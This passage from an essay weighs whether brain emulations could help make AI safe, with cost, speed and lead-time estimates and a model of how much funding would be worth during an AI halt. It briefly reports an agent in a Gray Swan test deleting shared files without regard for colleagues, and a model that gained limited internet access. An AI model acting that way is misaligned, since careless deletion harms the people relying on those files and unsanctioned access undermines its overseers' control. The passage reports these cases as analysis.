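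A wide range of motives can also make a system safer. If Dana were asked to free up space in shared storage, she would probably check whether a colleague needed a file before deleting it, even if nobody had told her to. The agent in Gray Swan's test had enough information to do the same but didn't. The X-ray program doesn't need this consideration for others because it can't delete anyone's files, but a short task description is a poor substitute for it when a job requires broad knowledge and the freedom to act.

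Copying only part of a brain might avoid copying the whole person. A partial emulation that only sorted images wouldn't need ambition any more than the X-ray program does. But its builders would have to know which parts of the brain they needed and which they could safely leave out, and they couldn't learn that from a map of the parts.

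## Whether emulations could arrive in time and be cheap enough to help

An emulated person with good values could help only if they existed in time and thought quickly or cheaply enough to be worth running. People who hoped for emulations often took the speed for granted, because software can run faster on a faster computer. Salamon based an argument for emulation on this assumption, and recent estimates of what an emulation would need let us check the numbers.

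### From four years to four thousand

Salamon imagined an arms race in which the competitors neglect safety because they are afraid of losing. The leader in such a race may have some time to spare. By Salamon's account, the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. Suppose the leader develops emulation first and has enough hardware to run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed. If the lead is L years and the emulations run at s times human speed, each one can think for

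s · L = 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 years

before the nearest rival catches up. The leader could use that time to design careful safety measures without falling behind.

Salamon saw another advantage in speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, used to joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. But emulations would speed up along with computers, so computers would never seem to them to get faster, and they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. Their speed would also make experiments seem slow. At 1,000 times human speed, they would wait what felt like nearly three years for a model that took one day to train. In four calendar years, they could do 4,000 years of thinking but only four years of experiments, so their speed would help much more with theory than with testing.

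The argument also assumes that emulation comes first, which was the part Salamon felt least sure about. Salamon mentioned another possible order, in which a partly controlled AGI builds the emulations and they then design a better AGI. Since AGI now seems likely to arrive first, this is the more relevant case. The leader then has to spend B years of its lead building the emulations, which leaves

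s · (L − B)

years of thought. B is probably a year or more, so a leader less than a year ahead would get nothing.

### What it would cost to run one emulation

The usual starting point is the estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues for a moderately detailed model. It has five compartments per neuron, and its synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. The computer updates every part 10,000 times for each second of brain activity, which takes 3.45 million operations per neuron and 80,000 per synapse:

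neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second

synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second

The synapses account for 98% of the work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* converts the total into H100s, a type of NVIDIA chip that AI companies use in large numbers. An H100 is fastest at multiplying large grids of numbers, which suits language models but not the sparse and irregular connections of a brain. On the kind of arithmetic a brain model needs, it manages about 67 trillion operations a second:

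1.4 × 10^19 / 6.7 × 10^13 ≈ 209,000 chips

Even this many chips would be too few, because they would spend most of their time waiting for data. Reading every synapse 10,000 times a second means moving about 27 exabytes (27 million terabytes) a second, which would take between 400,000 and a million chips.

Nearly all of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so in more than 99.9% of updates no signal has reached the synapse. Between signals, a synapse's state decays along a known curve. A program can leave the synapse alone until the next spike arrives, then calculate in one step how far it has decayed. That takes about 100 operations per spike, instead of 80,000 per second. The whole model speeds up by only 10 to 50 times, because the neurons still need constant updating and the chips must still send spikes to one another. Storing numbers in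 16 bits instead of 32 roughly doubles the speed again.

However, the model is a frozen emulation, and adding lasting changes in the synapses roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the memory required.

After all these adjustments, about 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic, but they couldn't hold the model. A chip has to store the state of a synapse even when the synapse is doing nothing, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory:

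3.5 petabytes / 80 gigabytes ≈ 44,000 chips

The memo rounds this to 40,000 and treats it as the pessimistic case. Its central figure of 20,000 and its optimistic figure of 10,000 assume that modellers can also delete many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has tested such deletion on a biologically detailed brain model, and using it to save money risks changing the character that the copy is supposed to preserve.

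At the central figure, and a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, one emulation costs

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

or about $350 million a year. The full range is $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. These are rough estimates, again from an appendix that Claude mostly wrote. The appendix names the cost of sending spikes between chips as its biggest unknown.

### Why an emulation would run at about human speed

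More hardware lets you run more emulations, but it doesn't easily make one emulation think faster. Each step of the model covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity and depends on the result of the previous step. To run at N times human speed, the computer has to finish each step in

100 / N microseconds

With 20,000 chips, each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, each chip has 20 microseconds per step, which leaves nine for handling synapses and exchanging spikes with other chips. At ten times human speed, it has only ten microseconds, less than it needs for the neurons alone. At 100 times, it would have one microsecond for the whole step, about as long as a message takes to travel to another chip and back. The memo therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed.

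The limit is a little less firm than it looks. Spreading the emulation over 40,000 chips would halve the time needed to compute the neurons, so ten times human speed might be possible at twice the price. The memo also assumes that all the chips must synchronise after every step. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) explains that simulators normally let each processor run independently for as long as the shortest delay between one neuron's spike and its effect on another. If engineers could keep neurons with very short delays between them on the same chip, the chips might need to communicate only every few steps.

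Actual simulations, though, suggest that even five times human speed is optimistic. Schöfmann and colleagues set the speed record for a standard test model of a small patch of cortex, with about 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses. The model ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four processors that keep all their data in on-chip memory. With eight processors, the speed dropped to 15.6 times at best, because communication took up more of the time. Researchers hope to reach 100 times. *Constructive community race* (2025), a review of work on the same model, reports that simulation times had already fallen about 100-fold. But the model has only about a millionth as many neurons as a human brain.

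The best evidence at full scale is the Fudan University run described earlier, reported in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022). One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about seven times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times. The memo quotes only the slower result. Even the faster one is 325 times slower than the memo's top speed, and the team's model was much easier to run than an emulation would be. It had simple neurons and too few synapses, left out learning, and advanced in steps of a full millisecond. The chips were older, with 16 gigabytes of memory each, so better hardware will close some of the gap. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a newer simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, so size is becoming less of an obstacle.

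### The lead-time argument with current numbers

The table applies these speeds to a four-year lead. The last column assumes that the leader spends the first year building the emulations.

| Speed | Thinking time if emulation comes first | Thinking time if building takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times human speed (Salamon's example) | 4,000 years | 3,000 years |
| 22.7 times (the record for a patch of cortex) | 91 years | 68 years |
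| 5 times (the memo's limit for a whole brain) | 20 years | 15 years |
| 1/65 (the brain-scale run by Lu and colleagues) | 22 days | 17 days |

So the 4,000 years shrink to 15 or 20, which could still be useful. Some problems need one person to follow a line of thought for a long time. If that takes fifteen years, adding colleagues can't reduce it to three.

The leader could also run several emulations at once, but not very many. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. One per cent of them could run 20 emulations. Over three years at five times human speed, they would do

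20 × 5 × 3 = 300 years

of thinking, which is what 100 living researchers would do in the same three years. The emulations would cost about $21 billion. At $200 an hour for a normal working year, the living researchers would cost about $120 million.

That makes the emulated work about 175 times as expensive. The memo's figures for the same speed, $8,000 an hour against $200, give a ratio of 40 because they count every hour an emulation thinks as an hour of work. A faithful copy of a person would need to sleep and rest, and would occupy the same chips while it did. An owner could avoid this by repeatedly restarting a well-rested copy, as Shulman imagined, but the copy would forget its work each time, which would defeat the purpose of giving one mind fifteen years to think.

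AI would be much cheaper than either. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulated person would need several hours. The memo acknowledges that such comparisons are imperfect, and a model's document is no substitute if you want the emulation's judgment. Still, it is hard to see why anyone would use an emulation for a job that didn't specifically need a human.

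Jacob Cannell similarly argued at the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop that emulation makes economic sense only if its total cost, including the scan, is no higher than that of AGI. But Cannell also suggested that it might be reasonable to pay once for a few very expensive emulations if they helped make AGI behave well and AGI then did the rest of the work.

### What could make emulations cheaper or faster

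Because memory determines the number of chips, cheaper memory would reduce the cost more than faster arithmetic would. Chips with four times as much memory would cut the number needed from 44,000 to 11,000 without deleting any synapses. But each chip would then have four times as many neurons to update, so the emulation would run more slowly unless the chips also calculated faster.

Zanichelli and colleagues compare a leading supercomputer of 2004 with El Capitan, a leading one of 2024. Arithmetic speed grew about 42,000-fold, but memory grew only 540-fold, or about 37% a year. If the cost of running an emulation fell as fast as memory grew, the price of an hour of emulated thought would take about 12 years to fall from $8,000, the memo's lowest figure, to $200, the cost of an hour of a skilled person's work. By the memo's estimate, El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of memory could already hold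 one emulation, so the obstacle is price rather than building a large enough machine.

Simpler neuron models would mainly make emulations faster. An integrate-and-fire neuron needs 4,000 to 40,000 operations a second, at least 80 times fewer than the five-compartment model, so the 11 microseconds per step would almost disappear. Communication would then limit the speed. The price would hardly change, because synapses take up most of the memory.

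But emulating the brain may require more detail. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a highly detailed model could require hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 compartments, updating the neurons would take 100 times as long, and the same 20,000 chips would run the emulation about 11 times slower than a living brain. Their estimate also leaves out glia and the slower chemical signals that spread through the brain.

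The largest savings would come from distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to reproduce what the emulation does. Carlsmith's estimate, which the memo cites, suggests that about 10^15 operations a second might be enough to match the brain's abilities. A distilled network could use the H100 chip's matrix-multiplication circuits, which reach roughly that speed. If arithmetic speed were the only limit, the network might run on a single H100 for $2 an hour.

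According to the memo, distillation should work fairly well for reproducing the next few seconds of a person's behaviour. It is much less certain to capture how their beliefs and memories would change over months or years, because the network would have to learn this from long runs of the original emulation. At five times human speed, one subjective year takes about ten weeks and costs about $70 million. A large AI company could afford this, but nobody knows how many such years the training would need. The emulated person would also have to live through those years to produce the data, which raises serious moral questions. If the brain divides neatly into regions, developers could train a small network for each region on its spikes, which would give them far more data than behaviour alone.

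Compressing an emulation into a network that learns to match a person's outputs would produce a simulation, which need not reproduce the causes of the person's behaviour. The argument that an emulation inherits a person's values depends on reproducing those causes, so compression could make a copied person practical to run while removing much of the reason to trust the copy. Training a separate network for each brain region would keep more of the causal structure but save less computation.

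One group at the 2023 workshop proposed skipping the expensive emulation. Its "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads" project would record everything a mouse saw and heard throughout its life, use machine learning to infer a network that behaved like the mouse, and then check the network against a scan of the mouse's connectome. The group estimated the cost at about $10 million. Comparing the network with the living mouse on new tasks would be especially informative, because it would test whether the network still behaves like the mouse outside its training data.

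### Why the case depends on halting AI development

According to the memo, emulations would have almost no role once AGI is available and getting cheaper and more capable. A developer who wanted to enhance an emulated person to superintelligence would be competing with AI that was already better and easier to improve. Someone might instead want an emulation as a record of human values. A few emulations would be enough for that, so price matters less, but they would probably arrive too late to guide the most important decisions. Developers can also learn a good deal about human values by interviewing living people.

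If governments stopped AI development because it had become too dangerous, there would be time to build emulations, and they wouldn't have to compete with better AI during the halt. They would still have to arrive before the halt broke down, so money spent on emulation today might help by making them arrive slightly sooner.

The memo works out how much that would be worth. Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing in any month. The chance that it lasts at least t months is then e^(−ht). Let emulations take T months to build with the extra money and T + D months without it. The money makes a difference only if the halt survives to month T but collapses during the next D months. The chance of that is

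V = e^(−hT) − e^(−h(T + D)) ≤ hD · e^(−hT)

A very stable halt makes V small, because emulations arrive in time anyway. A very fragile one also makes V small, because it collapses before emulations are ready in either case. To find the worst case for the halt, and so the best case for the funding, set the slope with respect to h to zero:

D · e^(−hT) · (1 − hT) = 0, so h = 1/T

The funding matters most when the expected length of the halt equals the time needed to build emulations. Substituting this value of h gives

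V ≤ D / (eT)

The memo uses a build time of 12 months and estimates that $100 million would save 0.3 months:

0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

| Expected length of the halt | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Most that saving 0.3 months could add |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1% |

Since the halt is unlikely to have exactly the right length, the memo uses 0.3%. It then multiplies this by a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle, a 10% chance that international politics would allow a halt if they were, and a reduction of ten percentage points in the risk of an existential catastrophe if emulations arrive in time:

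0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3 in a million

By this estimate, $100 million spent on emulation lowers the risk by about 0.0003 percentage points, which the memo calls poor value. Smaller grants are better value, since by the memo's estimate $10 million would save 0.15 months, half the benefit for a tenth of the money.

### Which inputs matter most

Every number in that multiplication is a guess. Changing the chance that emulations are useful, the chance of a halt and the time saved by a factor of three each, all in the same direction, would change the result by a factor of 27. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what you would have to believe to get a particular result than for estimating the result itself.

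The figure of 0.3 months also comes from a series of guesses. The memo assumes that, if AGI is five years away, the whole field's work before then will shorten the time later needed to build emulations by one month, and that $100 million pays for about 30% of that work. The figure is low partly because the field can't absorb much money quickly. It is small, and hiring and training people and setting up laboratories takes years. The most valuable project, finding the brain's update rules, also might make little progress without AI nearly as capable as AGI.

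The build time deserves more scrutiny than it gets. Twelve months is plausible only if highly capable AI does most of the research. A halt that began before such AI existed, or that banned its use, would leave the work to people and weaker tools, and emulation would take decades. Suppose it took 20 years, and that a large programme could save three of them. The same formula gives

36 / (2.718 × 240) ≈ 5.5%

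The three-year figure is invented, and saving that much time might cost far more than $100 million. But the example suggests that early funding could matter much more if governments stop AI before AGI than after. The halt would also have to last for decades, which is much harder to imagine.

At the start of December 2026, no government had imposed a halt of either kind. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in the US Congress to pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI, but it hadn't become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. OpenAI did stop training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*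 (2026), but resumed after 11 days.

### The case for speeding up emulation anyway

The Foresight Institute brought about 30 researchers to Oxfordshire in May 2023 to consider whether emulation could arrive much sooner. Many people had come to expect AGI earlier, and some hoped that human-like software could reduce the danger if it was available in time. The workshop's report lists three conditions for this strategy: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to greatly speed up emulation, and the effort must not create other serious risks.

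Some participants thought progress could be accelerated a great deal. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, suggested somebody could upload a human brain within five years. He thought a scan of every synapse would take less than a year and cost under $100 million, and that transformers could learn to translate the brain's structure into a working model, much as they had learned language. David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, presented a plan for a scenario in which AGI was ten years away. It combined expansion microscopy with experiments on slices of human brain and on organoids, which are small clusters of lab-grown brain tissue. AI would then fill in the properties that the scan didn't show.

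McIntyre's plan now looks much too optimistic. More than three years later, nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses, and the memo's estimate for equipment to scan a human brain is about 40 times McIntyre's. But nobody has tried either plan with substantial funding. The workshop's three winning projects received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. According to the memo, donors are unlikely to give enough to make much difference, but spending on the scale of AI research, hundreds of billions of dollars a year, would bring emulation meaningfully closer.

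The workshop's participants also suggested that neurotechnology might help without a finished emulation, by giving AI developers better ways to collect human feedback or by helping people supervise systems more capable than themselves. This work could produce results within a few years, so most of the objections about timing don't apply to it. Interest seems to have grown, since a follow-up workshop in Berkeley in 2024 attracted 60 experts.

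80,000 Hours falls between the two sides. It lists emulation as "sometimes recommended" and thinks research on how to govern it could be important, but isn't sure that speeding up emulation would be good. It argues in favour that emulation should give more warning than other AI, because researchers will very likely emulate a worm long before a person. But it also raises the possibility, discussed earlier, that emulation research would help people build less safe AI.

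80,000 Hours thinks work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other AI is very dangerous and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. Many people believe the first condition, but the second is hard to believe at present levels of funding, when $100 million might bring emulation forward by about nine days.
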